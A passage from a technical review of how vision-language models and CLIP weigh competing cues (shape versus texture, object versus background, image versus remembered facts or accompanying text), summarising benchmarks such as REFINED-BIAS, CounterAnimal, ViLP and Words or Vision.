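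Reading is relevant to many questions, so this preference does not count as a bias under every definition. The experiments never put a written word in conflict with an object, so they measure cue sensitivity, not cue preference, and only indirectly support the claim that data determine the preference.

While other researchers have tried to suppress reading in models that were already trained, Lin and colleagues also trained a larger model on the 107 million image-text pairs left after removing all images with detected text. For pictures of single words, its average similarity between the picture and the correct word was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION-2B. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for CLIP and 66.6% for OpenCLIP. However, it was trained on about a quarter as many pairs as CLIP and a twentieth as many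 as OpenCLIP, so these results don't show how much the filtering itself affected accuracy.

### Captions that leave things out

Captions can also create a preference by what they omit. Contrastive models tend to be better at recognising objects than attributes such as colour or material, and some researchers had concluded that the models are biased towards objects. Poor accuracy alone does not show this, since attributes may just be harder. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, therefore defined a separate measure:

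MOAD = ½ · mean over objects (sim⁺ − sim⁻) − ½ · mean over attributes (sim⁺ − sim⁻)

For an object, sim⁺ is the average similarity between the vectors of pictures that show it, and sim⁻ is the average similarity between those vectors and the vectors of pictures that do not. The attribute terms work the same way. A positive score means that sharing an object makes two pictures' vectors more similar than sharing an attribute does. Most of the 98 contrastive models studied scored above zero.

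Attribute words outnumber object words in LAION-2B captions, so word frequency does not explain the preference for objects. Schrodi and colleagues argue that the preference depends on how likely a word is to appear in the caption of an image it applies to, P(word | image), rather than how common the word is in the dataset, P(word). Suppose a photograph shows one main object with ten visible attributes, and its caption names the object and two of the attributes. The caption has twice as many attribute words as object words, but the object is certain to be named, while each attribute has only a one in five chance.

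The image encoder has to produce its vector without seeing the caption, so it does best to emphasise what the caption probably mentions. A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let the encoder represent a red car as

v = a · e_car + b · e_red, with a² + b² = 1

where e_car and e_red are perpendicular vectors of length one. A caption that says only "car" has the vector e_car, and one that says "red car" has (e_car + e_red)/√2. If a share p of captions mention the colour, the average similarity between picture and caption is

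(1 − p) · a + p · (a + b)/√2

This is largest when b/a = p / (√2(1 − p) + p). The colour gets as much weight as the car when p = 1, but only 15% as much when p = 0.2. The calculation leaves out the part of training that pushes a picture away from other captions. That part could give colour more weight if the other captions in a batch also mentioned cars.

Schrodi and colleagues tested their explanation on images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, line thickness and other attributes. They trained five contrastive models on captions that always named one factor, different for each model, and one other factor chosen at random. Each model came to favour the factor its captions always named. In another experiment, they left the images unchanged and named the digit in every caption, but varied how many other attributes the captions included. As the captions named more attributes,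 the bias towards the digit shrank and overall accuracy improved.

This is strong evidence that captions can set a preference, because the pictures did not change. The evidence from real data is less direct. Schrodi and colleagues also trained CLIP models on CC12M with full, half and quarter captions. The main effect they describe is on the modality gap, the distance between the regions where image vectors and text vectors lie, which was smaller with fuller captions. They attribute this gap to the same missing information, so the result supports the mechanism but does not measure object bias.

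Reducing a model's object bias may not make it better at recognising attributes such as colour. Across the 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object bias and accuracy on attributes. Models that recognised objects well generally recognised attributes well too, whatever their bias.

### When several cues predict equally well

Captions and counts would be enough to predict a preference if networks used each cue in proportion to how well it predicts the answer. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by making several cues equally predictive. The training pictures showed simple shapes on a black background, in three classes. An object's colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same class, so a network could get every answer right from any one of them. The test pictures mixed the cues. A network that followed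 only colour would score 100% when the researchers marked its answers by colour, and 33.3%, or chance, when they marked them by any other cue.

The networks relied overwhelmingly on colour. A fully connected network and a vision transformer, the type of encoder in many CLIP models, used it almost exclusively. ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers made colour uninformative about the class, the networks relied on size instead. The order of preference hardly changed over ten training runs with different starting weights.

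How often cues and labels occurred together cannot explain this choice. In the training set, each colour occurred with its class exactly as often as each shape did, so someone who had only these counts would have predicted equal use of colour and shape.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the choice by how complex a function each cue requires. They looked for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn to label the pictures by each cue with under 1% error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. The theory on which they draw puts an upper limit on the probability p(f) that a random choice of weights produces a function f:

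p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants, with a positive. Few settings of a network's weights therefore produce a complex function, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. Nobody can compute K(f) exactly, so the parameter counts serve as a rough substitute. They put the cues in the same order as ResNet-20's preferences. The researchers also perturbed the weights of networks that followed shape, size or orientation, then retrained them. The larger the perturbation, the more the networks shifted to colour.

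In a version with photographs of faces, ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age. They classified new pictures perfectly when all three cues agreed, but none of the cues fully accounted for this accuracy, which suggests that the networks had also found a cue that nobody had labelled. This is another problem for audits, because researchers can count only the cues they think to label.

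These small classifiers date from 2021, and later work with artificial data, described in the previous section, confirmed that how easily a cue can be extracted can matter more than how well it predicts the answer. To predict a preference from a dataset, a researcher would need to know both how well each cue predicts the answer and how easily the network can learn it. The LAION-400M audit measures only the first. It may have succeeded with gender partly because gender is usually easy to see in a picture, so the ease of the cue varies little between occupations.

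### Planting a shortcut in image-caption pairs

Something similar happens in contrastive training. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen et al., 2024) gave each photograph in two standard collections its own number, pasted onto the image as handwritten digits and added to the end of each caption. The original content remained, so a model could match images to captions using the scene, the number or both. This is an extreme, controlled version of the parrot captions in LAION-2B.

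The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. With the numbers present, both models matched new images and captions perfectly. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero, and CLIP was worse at matching captions to scenes than it had been before fine-tuning.

Two further experiments rule out the simplest alternative explanations. When the numbers appeared only in the images or only in the captions, CLIP's accuracy did not fall and VSE++'s fell slightly at most, so the digits were not covering important parts of the pictures. Bleeker and colleagues also varied how many different numbers they used. With eight numbers and a batch of 64 pairs, for instance, about eight pairs would share each number, and a model would still need information from the scene to tell them apart. As the numbers came closer to being unique, the models relied on them more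 and did worse without them.

The result for VSE++ is more extreme than theory suggests. Bleeker and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that contrastive training with several captions per image discards details that only some of the captions mention. That would still leave what all the captions share, such as the main object. VSE++ failed to learn even that, because the number alone was enough to solve the training task. Two training changes meant to prevent such shortcuts recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

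CLIP's decline also shows that a small amount of later training can override what a model learnt from its original data. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of social bias in CLIP, reviews several earlier experiments with similar results. In one, bias from pretraining had no effect on bias in the final task. In another, it mattered only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or themselves biased. Most of the evidence in this section concerns CLIP. In a generative model that takes its image encoder from CLIP, the preferences may depend as much on the data used to join the encoder to the language model, which an audit of LAION-400M would not cover.

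The source of some preferences is still unknown. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) reports that many kinds of CLIP model favour the centre of an image. The bias also appears in encoders that don't summarise the image in a single special token, so this design cannot be the whole cause, and how the bias arises in those other encoders is still unknown. The training data is an obvious candidate because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. But counting centred subjects would only establish a correlation. A proper test would train the same model again on images cropped so that the subject is equally likely to appear anywhere.

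## Tests that set one visual cue against another

Researchers have to measure a preference before they can trace it to the training data, and they usually do this by setting two cues against each other in one picture. Making the pictures is the hard part, because both cues should be easy to recognise and nothing else in the picture should affect the answer.

### How to make a cue-conflict image

The cat with elephant skin belongs to a set of 1,280 pictures that Geirhos and colleagues made by style transfer. This technique runs two pictures, one for content and one for style, through a network trained to recognise objects. It then adjusts a third image until its activations resemble those of the content picture and its Gram matrices resemble those of the style picture. A Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of features i and j in a layer:

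G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

where F_i(p) is the activation of feature i at position p. The sum runs over the whole picture, so G records which features occur together but not where they occur. It can capture the wrinkled grey of an elephant's skin without the elephant's outline.

Kim and colleagues describe how the set was put together. It covers 16 broad ImageNet classes, with 160 pictures supplying the shapes (ten per class) and 48 supplying the textures (three per class). These allow 7,680 pairings, of which the set uses 1,280, and some source pictures appear more often than others. In 80 of the results both cues belong to the same class, so researchers leave those out. The score for the rest is

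shape bias = shape accuracy / (shape accuracy + texture accuracy)

Shape accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model names the class of the outline, and texture accuracy is the share for which it names the class of the surface. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, leaving out answers that match neither. If a model gives 600 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 300 answers that match neither, its shape bias is 600/900, or 67%.

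### Shape and texture in generative models

Gavrikov and colleagues gave this test to generative models in two forms. In one, the model chose from the lettered list of sixteen classes. In the other, it wrote a short description, and a separate text model matched the description to the nearest class name.

All the models had a shape bias between that of ResNet-50 (22%) and that of people (96%). It ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% with the list. With descriptions it ranged from 54.1% to 73.2%, apart from outliers as low as 38.2%. CLIP's ViT-L/14, the image encoder in many of these models, scored about 60% by itself. GPT-4V had poor accuracy and an unusually strong preference for texture. It refused to answer 131 of the 1,280 list questions, and 60.4% of its descriptions were too general to name a class.

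Most of the models scored above CLIP's 60%, but the comparison of eleven models with their own encoders gives little evidence that adding a language model makes a system more shape-driven. Five scored higher than their encoder and six lower, and only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Language may matter more while the encoder itself is training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard encoders mostly followed texture on cue-conflict pictures made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, while encoders trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape.

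Gavrikov and colleagues base their claim that the encoder keeps both cues partly on error consistency, which measures how far two systems succeed and fail on the same pictures:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here a shape answer counts as a success and any other answer as an error. The highest κ between a model and its encoder was 0.787, from which the researchers infer that at least 20% of decisions can differ. But κ adjusts for chance agreement, so it is not the share of decisions that agree. If both systems give the shape answer for about half the pictures, chance agreement is 50%, and a κ of 0.787 means they agree on about 89%. The generative models were also up to 24 points less accurate than their encoders, and extra mistakes lower κ even if they are unrelated to shape or texture.

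The remaining evidence is that the three models whose answer probabilities the researchers could read were nearly certain of their answers. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second most probable answer did not match the conflicting cue in 70.7% of cases. If the language model had received both cues and merely favoured one, the other should usually have come second. The language model may therefore have discarded the conflicting cue, as Gavrikov and colleagues conclude, or the cue may have been too faint in the picture for the encoder to detect.

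### Changing the preference with words

Researchers can also test a generative model by asking it to attend to one cue, which they cannot do with an ordinary classifier. Gavrikov and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Identify the primary shape in the image" and equivalents for texture. They then had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, telling it each time what shape bias and accuracy the last one had produced. The 49% to 72% range mentioned earlier comes from the most extreme prompts for one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, whose accuracy changed little. The search used the test pictures themselves, so these figures show that such prompts exist but do not measure how well a prompt would work on new pictures.

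Prompts for texture generally shifted the answers more than prompts for shape, which often did no better than neutral wording. Synonyms for "shape" and "texture" also had some effect, so the models were responding to more than one word. A version of InternVL with a larger language model was no easier to steer. Instructions had a similarly limited effect on human participants, whose shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape and name the texture.

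Prompting had a smaller effect on another pair of cues. Gavrikov and colleagues blended the coarse structure (low spatial frequencies) of one picture with the fine detail (high frequencies) of another. Under the neutral prompt, LLaVA-NeXT 7B followed the coarse structure in 52.4% of its cue-matching answers. The best prompts lowered this only to 48.7% or raised it only to 54.5%.

### Problems with the repainted pictures

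All these scores assume that both cues are clear in every picture, which Kim and colleagues dispute. In one of their examples, elephant texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable, and in another, clock texture hides a bear's outline. A model that answers "elephant" for the first picture may have named the only cue visible.

The cues also overlap. Kim and colleagues ranked the classes by how well networks recognised them from the repainted outlines, and compared this ranking with rankings for plain silhouettes and for edge drawings. The ranking for repainted outlines was similar to the one for edge drawings but not to the one for silhouettes, so repainted outlines are a poor test of overall form. Accuracy on the textures correlated with accuracy on pure shapes, although the textures were supposed to exclude shape. This is unsurprising, because the features that style transfer combines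 in a Gram matrix can respond to small shapes as well as to surfaces.

People also find the pictures ambiguous. Kim and colleagues had 88 participants each do 100 classification tasks, half on shape and half on texture. The participants' chance-corrected agreement about the repainted pictures was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. The 96% human shape bias may therefore arise partly because people could not identify some of the textures.

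Another problem is that the score depends on which answers are permitted. Suppose a picture combines a cat's shape with a dog's texture, and a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third. If the scoring considers only "cat" and "dog", it records a shape answer, even though the network's top prediction was "rabbit". For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, average accuracy under restricted labels was 20% for shape and 30% for texture, which gives a shape bias of 40%. When the networks could choose from all the labels, the averages were 4% and 21%, which gives a shape bias of 16%. The choice of labels alone can therefore more than halve the score.

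The lettered list used with generative models also restricts their answers. Written descriptions restrict them less, although the matching step still assigns each description to a class. Models that could do both tasks had an average shape bias of 61.6% with the list and 63.9% with descriptions, so the list probably does not explain why they favour shape.

### REFINED-BIAS

To avoid these problems, Kim and colleagues built a new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, which shows each cue separately. They define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of different sizes, and shape as geometry that does not repeat, including the silhouette and distinctive parts. Ten of its classes, such as clock and hourglass, are easiest to recognise by shape, and ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, by texture. Each class has 300 pictures, which people inspected after processing. Participants' agreement rose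 to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

The score uses the rank of the correct class among all the network's possible answers. For N pictures that show only shape,

shape sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

where r_i is the rank of the correct class for picture i. If it comes first, second and hundredth on three pictures, sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/100)/3, or about 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be 0.33 and would treat the second and third pictures as equally bad. Texture sensitivity works the same way, and

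shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

This is still a ratio, so by itself it would hide cue sensitivity just as the older score does, but Kim and colleagues report the two sensitivities alongside it.

Several earlier conclusions change with the new test:

| Models | Repainted pictures | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Texture preference of 0.77 | Texture preference of 0.49 |
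| ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels | Stronger shape preference | No significant change in preference |
| ResNet-50 trained on pictures with misleading textures | No significant change in preference | Stronger shape preference |
| Three OpenCLIP encoders | Significant shape preference in one | Significant shape preference in all three |
| ResNets stored at lower numerical precision | Shape preference rises | Shape preference and both sensitivities fall |

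REFINED-BIAS also resolves a disagreement about how shape preference relates to accuracy. On the repainted pictures, the more accurate networks favoured texture when only the training method varied, but favoured shape when only the architecture varied. On REFINED-BIAS, networks with a stronger shape preference were more accurate in both cases. Across training methods, the more accurate networks were also better at using both shape and texture.

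The two tests measure different things, so the ResNet-50 result does not necessarily reverse the best-known finding in this field, although it appears to. A network that recognised every class from a pure outline and every class from a pure surface would have a shape preference of 0.5 on REFINED-BIAS, even if it followed the surface every time the two conflicted. REFINED-BIAS measures cue sensitivity very well, and it can show whether a texture answer came from an inability to recognise shape. It never puts two cues in the same picture, so it cannot show which one a network follows when they conflict.

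Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that it gave the results they expected for each training method. This is weaker evidence than an independent measure of preference, especially since some methods were represented by only three networks. Their main experiments covered convolutional networks, vision transformers, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. None of these models generates text answers, so it is unclear how much the scores of generative models would change.

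### Animals against the wrong background

Background tests can use ordinary photographs, which avoids the oddities of style transfer. The best-known set for CLIP is CounterAnimal, which Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They collected photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings, discarded unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then classified the photographs with a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy went into the "common" group and the one with the lowest into the "uncommon" group.

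The finished set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs in the common group and 5,926 in the uncommon one. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. One version of the paper calls the groups "easy" and "hard", which fits the procedure better because the researchers sorted the backgrounds by the model's accuracy and did not count how often each one occurs in LAION-400M.

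Overall accuracy fell by 30.2 points between the groups for the model used to select them, and by about 9 to 24 points for the other CLIP models tested. Some of the difference is probably an artefact, because a group chosen for one model's failures will include failures peculiar to that model. But the other models were also less accurate on the same backgrounds, even when trained on different data.

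The training data also made a difference. Among CLIP models with the same encoder design, ViT-B/16, the fall was 20.9 points after training on LAION-400M, 20.0 after training on LAION-2B, which is about five times larger, and 14.4 after training on a carefully filtered collection of two billion pairs. Filtering therefore seems to have helped more than size, although the models may also differ in how they were trained. In a more controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine classes, in which 80% of the pictures in each class had a background colour specific to that class. CLIP's contrastive objective did not really protect against this shortcut any better than ordinary supervised training.

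Models trained only on ImageNet lost about 8 to 20 points, generally less than CLIP models with similar encoders. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is not always the more robust of the two. Their test favours this conclusion because they selected for CLIP's failures. They did so deliberately, because earlier tests had selected for the failures of ImageNet models and so favoured CLIP. Neither kind of test ranks the models neutrally. Two generative models also did worse on the uncommon backgrounds. When choosing from twenty easily confused labels, LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 40.1% to 30.1% and MiniGPT-4 from 48.0% to 39.7%.

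### How much of the gap is background?

A fall in accuracy measures reliance on background only if the animals are equally easy to recognise in both groups. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, checked this by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation model to outline each object, replaced everything else with grey, and cropped the picture to the object. If the background had caused the whole accuracy gap between the groups, the gap should have vanished, but for CLIP it fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. They used the correct label to choose which object to keep, but choosing without it gave almost the same result, 8.8 points.

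More than half of the gap therefore remains when the background is removed. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the uncommon photographs may be harder for many possible reasons. The other 6.5 points can't be attributed to the background alone, because cropping also makes the animal larger. They report a much smaller reduction, from 17.0 points to 15.2, for AlphaCLIP, which receives the object's outline as an extra input. That result is less informative about the cause of the gap, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

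Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to sort the errors by cause. Their method groups similar patches of a picture, prevents CLIP from attending to one group at a time, and records how much the picture's match with the predicted label falls. They counted an error as background-driven if the most important patches lay mainly in the background. Unlike a purely behavioural test, this method changes the encoder's internal processing.

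CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the uncommon ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The proportion of background-driven errors was nearly the same in both groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%. These errors account for less than 1.5 points of the gap, whether the percentages are of all errors or of all photographs. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

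This probably understates the influence of background. In the earlier example of a distant animal on grass, the animal looked more like a horse, but the grass changed the answer to "cow". Most of the evidence for "cow" could still lie on the animal, since it also looks much like a cow. The method would then record a confusion between similar animals, even though a different background would have changed the answer.

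A second experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this reading. They used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes, with 50 pictures each, against twenty new backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing may have damaged some of the objects, but backgrounds clearly matter a lot for certain classes. *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that includes CounterAnimal, still takes the accuracy gap as evidence that CLIP relies partly on background. That inference is reasonable as long as the size of the gap isn't taken as a measure of how much CLIP relies on background.

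### Shape against colour

In all these tests the model applies categories that it learnt in training. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, instead taught Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o new categories within the prompt. They photographed toy geometric objects, so the pictures could not have been in the training data, and set three tasks:

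- In the one-category task, the model saw three objects of the same shape and colour with an invented name, and had to decide whether the name also applied to objects that matched only in shape or only in colour.
- In the two-category task, it might learn that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and then had to name a yellow cube.
- In the odd-one-out task, one object differed from the rest in shape and another in colour, and the model had to pick the one that did not belong.

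The test had no correct answers, and simple shapes and colours should be easy to recognise, so the models' choices probably did not result from failing to detect a cue. The models leaned moderately towards shape, which shows that neural networks do not inevitably prefer colour, even though the small classifiers that Scimeca and colleagues trained from scratch had relied on it overwhelmingly.

The researchers repeated the tasks with written descriptions in place of photographs. In both naming tasks, all three models favoured shape more strongly with photographs than with descriptions. In the one-category task, however, Claude and GPT-4o refused to extend the name to anything when given descriptions, so for these two models the comparison is between a preference and a refusal. In the odd-one-out task, Claude favoured shape more strongly with descriptions. GPT-4o appeared to do the same, but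 its result was not statistically significant.

Word order also mattered. The models relied more on shape after reading "an object that has shape cube and color red" than after reading the same description with colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the first property as more important, as people sometimes do. These descriptions involve no picture, so the effect cannot come from the image encoder, and some of what looks like a visual preference may come from the language model.

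### The colour of words

Colour can also affect an answer when it carries no information about the question. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, made pictures of short sentences that mixed praise and criticism, such as one calling a system excellent but its design terrible. They coloured either the positive or the negative words and asked four open models whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative. With these answers scored as +1, 0 and −1, the effect of a colour scheme is

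B = mean score with coloured words − mean score with all words black

For Qwen2-VL-7B, B reached +0.42 when the positive words were green or blue and −0.48 when the negative words were red. B would be +0.42 if, for example, 42 of the 100 sentences moved up one step and the rest stayed the same. B ranged from −0.36 to +0.16 for IDEFICS2-8B and stayed within 0.06 of zero for two LLaVA models. These are the largest effects among 36 colour schemes, so they overstate the effect of a typical scheme.

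Ide and colleagues interpret the shifts as learned associations between colours and meanings. But colouring a word also makes it stand out, and blue worked as well as green, which suggests that emphasis explains at least part of the effect.

The influence of colour also depended on what other cues were available. In longer texts with positive words in one half and negative words in the other, Qwen2-VL-7B always followed the second half, regardless of colour. IDEFICS2-8B usually followed the first half, but colour affected it even more than before. Because the same model can be very sensitive to colour in one layout and indifferent to it in another, a single score for "colour bias" would not have captured this variation.

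### What answers alone can settle

Together, behavioural tests can narrow down the explanation for a preference without access to the model's activations. If a model follows texture when it conflicts with shape but recognises the same shapes when they appear alone, an inability to use shape does not explain the preference. If replacing the background while leaving the object intact changes the answer, the answer depended on the background.

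Prompt steering can also give evidence about which cues a generative model's image encoder preserves. In the models that Gavrikov and colleagues describe, the prompt does not reach the image encoder. If one prompt produces "cat" for the repainted cat and another produces "elephant", the encoder must have passed on evidence for both, unless one answer was a lucky guess. This is better evidence that the encoder preserves both cues than the disagreement between models and their encoders.

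However, it covers only the pictures whose answers change. If a model answers "cat" under every prompt, the elephant texture may be missing from the encoder's output, or the language model may receive it but not use it, and the answers would be the same either way. The answers of one trained model also cannot show whether its preference came from the training data.

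## Tests that set the image against text or prior knowledge

The cues in the previous section were all part of the image. A vision-language model can also answer from facts it learnt in training, or from text that accompanies the question. To test how much a model relies on remembered facts, researchers use counterfactual images, which change one feature of something familiar, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg. To test how much it relies on accompanying text, they add a passage to the prompt that contradicts the image.

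A researcher can edit or delete a passage in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. This is harder to do with a remembered fact, which is stored somewhere in the model's weights and may be triggered by the image itself. But the right answer is clearer when the image conflicts with a remembered fact than when it conflicts with text. Someone who asks how many legs the animal in a picture has wants the number shown in the picture, whereas a caption that disagrees with a photograph may be more reliable than the photograph.

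### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made 1,392 test images, a total that counts each picture at three sizes. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal and to alter the logos of car and shoe makers, such as the three stripes of Adidas. They used code to change a star or stripe on national flags, a piece on chessboards, and a row or column on game boards. The generators sometimes failed to make the requested change. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five.

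The questions were neutral, such as how many legs the animal has. Many earlier tests had put a false statement into the question itself, so a wrong answer could have come from the wording. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) first answered questions about unaltered pictures and got every one right. Their average accuracy on the test images was far lower:

| Test images | Average accuracy |
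|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% |
| National flags | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% |
| Game boards | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% |
| Mean of the seven groups | 17.05% |

The models did worse on remembered facts than the mean of 17.05% suggests. Without the illusions and the grids, the other five groups average 9.2%. Guessing would score about 50% on the illusion questions, because they have yes-or-no answers and half of the images are the original illusions. The grids don't test remembered facts, because the researchers invented them. One cell in each grid breaks the pattern of its neighbours, and a model goes wrong by continuing the pattern.

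On average, 75.70% of all the models' answers, right and wrong, matched the usual fact or, for the grids, the surrounding pattern. The percentage is higher among wrong answers alone. On the grids, answers that followed the neighbouring cells made up 43.45% of all answers and 56.02% of the wrong ones.

As with the distant animal on grass, the usual answer can be the best guess when the picture is unclear, and some of the altered details were hard to see. Model accuracy was 0.44% on car logos, which are often tiny, and 17.57% on shoe logos. People working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%. Two models trained specifically to count, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02% and gave the usual answer less than half as often as the five main models.

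Vo and colleagues report that linear probes on the image encoders of such models reached 95.26% accuracy on leg counting, so the count was at least decodable before the language model processed the image features. Poor visual encoding is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the errors. Writing the subject's name on the picture, for example "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by a further two to six points, although the stripes were as visible as before. Telling the models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image helped only slightly.

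Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and lowered the share of answers giving the usual number from 75.70% to 35.12%. That share fell by about twice as much as accuracy rose, so many answers probably changed from the usual number to another wrong one. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the model to recall the usual fact. But for the photographs they cut out the object, which may also have made its parts easier to find and count. They redrew the flags and boards with code, which sometimes made them look very different.

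Longer reasoning had a similar effect. On the questions used for this comparison, accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then declined, while the share of usual answers kept falling. The decline in accuracy therefore came from new mistakes rather than a return to the remembered fact. This pattern is a correlation, and models may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them. o3 did not reason on 36.1% of the questions. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge the picture with code, its accuracy kept rising with the time it spent, but it used these tools on only 29.66% of questions, and its overall accuracy rose by 1.9 points.

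These percentages are for models from the first half of 2025. Vo and colleagues add that GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later that year, were similarly inaccurate and biased. *CounterCount* (2026) applies a similar test to sixteen newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It has 554 pairs of images, one factual and one altered, and measures both accuracy on the altered images and how often the model gives the usual count for them. Its standard setting turns reasoning off, which could affect the results considerably if newer models also depend on it to notice the change.

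### ViLP: one question, three pictures

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a benchmark that does not depend mainly on counting. It has 300 questions, each paired with three pictures. One question states that zebras usually have stripes and asks what pattern is on the zebra's body. The pictures show a zebra with stripes, one with spots and one with a checkerboard pattern. Because the wording stays the same, only the picture can account for a change of answer. A model that has simply learnt to avoid the obvious answer will get the striped zebra wrong.

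The researchers chose questions and pictures to meet four conditions. Let Q be the question, I an altered picture, a_prior the usual answer and a_test the answer that the altered picture supports:

- P(a_prior | Q) is high and P(a_test | Q) is low, so that someone who hears only the question gives the usual answer.
- P(a_test | Q, I) is high and P(a_prior | Q, I) is low, so that seeing the picture reverses this.

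Both held up well in checks. Without a picture, GPT-4o gave the usual answer to 92.3% of the questions and never gave either of the other two answers. People who saw the altered pictures answered 98.3% of the questions correctly. Among the models tested on these pictures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 70.0%, followed by Llama-3.2-Vision-11B at 67.3% and GPT-4o at 66.2%. All these models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

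The opening statement about zebras is meant as a distraction, but removing it did not always help. Without it, LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 35.3% to 41.5%, whereas GPT-4o fell to 56.0%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the statement helps a stronger model identify what the question is about. The scoring can also understate accuracy because it accepts only one-word answers. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.7%, but another 43.3% of its answers were correct but too long.

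The scores are much higher than those for the five-legged dogs. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, but so may the alterations, since a checkerboard zebra is easier to notice than an extra leg or stripe. If the alterations do contribute, a test of remembered facts measures both how strongly a model has learned the fact and how clearly the picture contradicts it.

### "Blind faith in text"

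In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts between the picture and a passage in the prompt. They used 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, documents, mathematical figures and the brands behind web pages. They paired each question separately with a passage that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one that was irrelevant. GPT-4o wrote the supporting and misleading passages for all but the brand questions. They warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

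The researchers asked each of ten models for an answer from the image alone, from the text alone and from both. They kept the cases where the first two answers differed and computed

text preference ratio = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

where p_text and p_image are the shares of combined answers that match the text-only and image-only answers. With misleading text about everyday photographs, the ratio was 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and the model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 28.7%. Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text".

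The phrase fits some models much better than others. Claude Sonnet had a ratio of 9.6% on the same questions and lost no accuracy, while the smaller Claude Haiku had a ratio of 82.7%. GPT-4o's ratio was 27.1% for everyday photographs, 18.0% for documents, 49.0% for mathematical figures and 0.8% for brands. Like shape bias, the ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B had a fairly low ratio of 29.2% on everyday photographs, but its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 50.8%, probably in part because the text led it to give answers that matched neither source.

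The ratio fell from 85.5% to 67.6% as the language model in LLaVA-NeXT grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters. In Phi3.5, it rose when the text came before the image. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Models also tended to follow the text when they were confident of their answer from the text alone and unsure of their answer from the image alone, and to follow the image when the reverse was true.

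Deng and colleagues trace the preference to training data that contain far more text than image-text pairs. With N text-only examples and M examples that include images, their upper limit on the model's expected error includes the term

N/(N + M) · ε_cross for questions with images, and M/(N + M) · ε_cross for questions with text only

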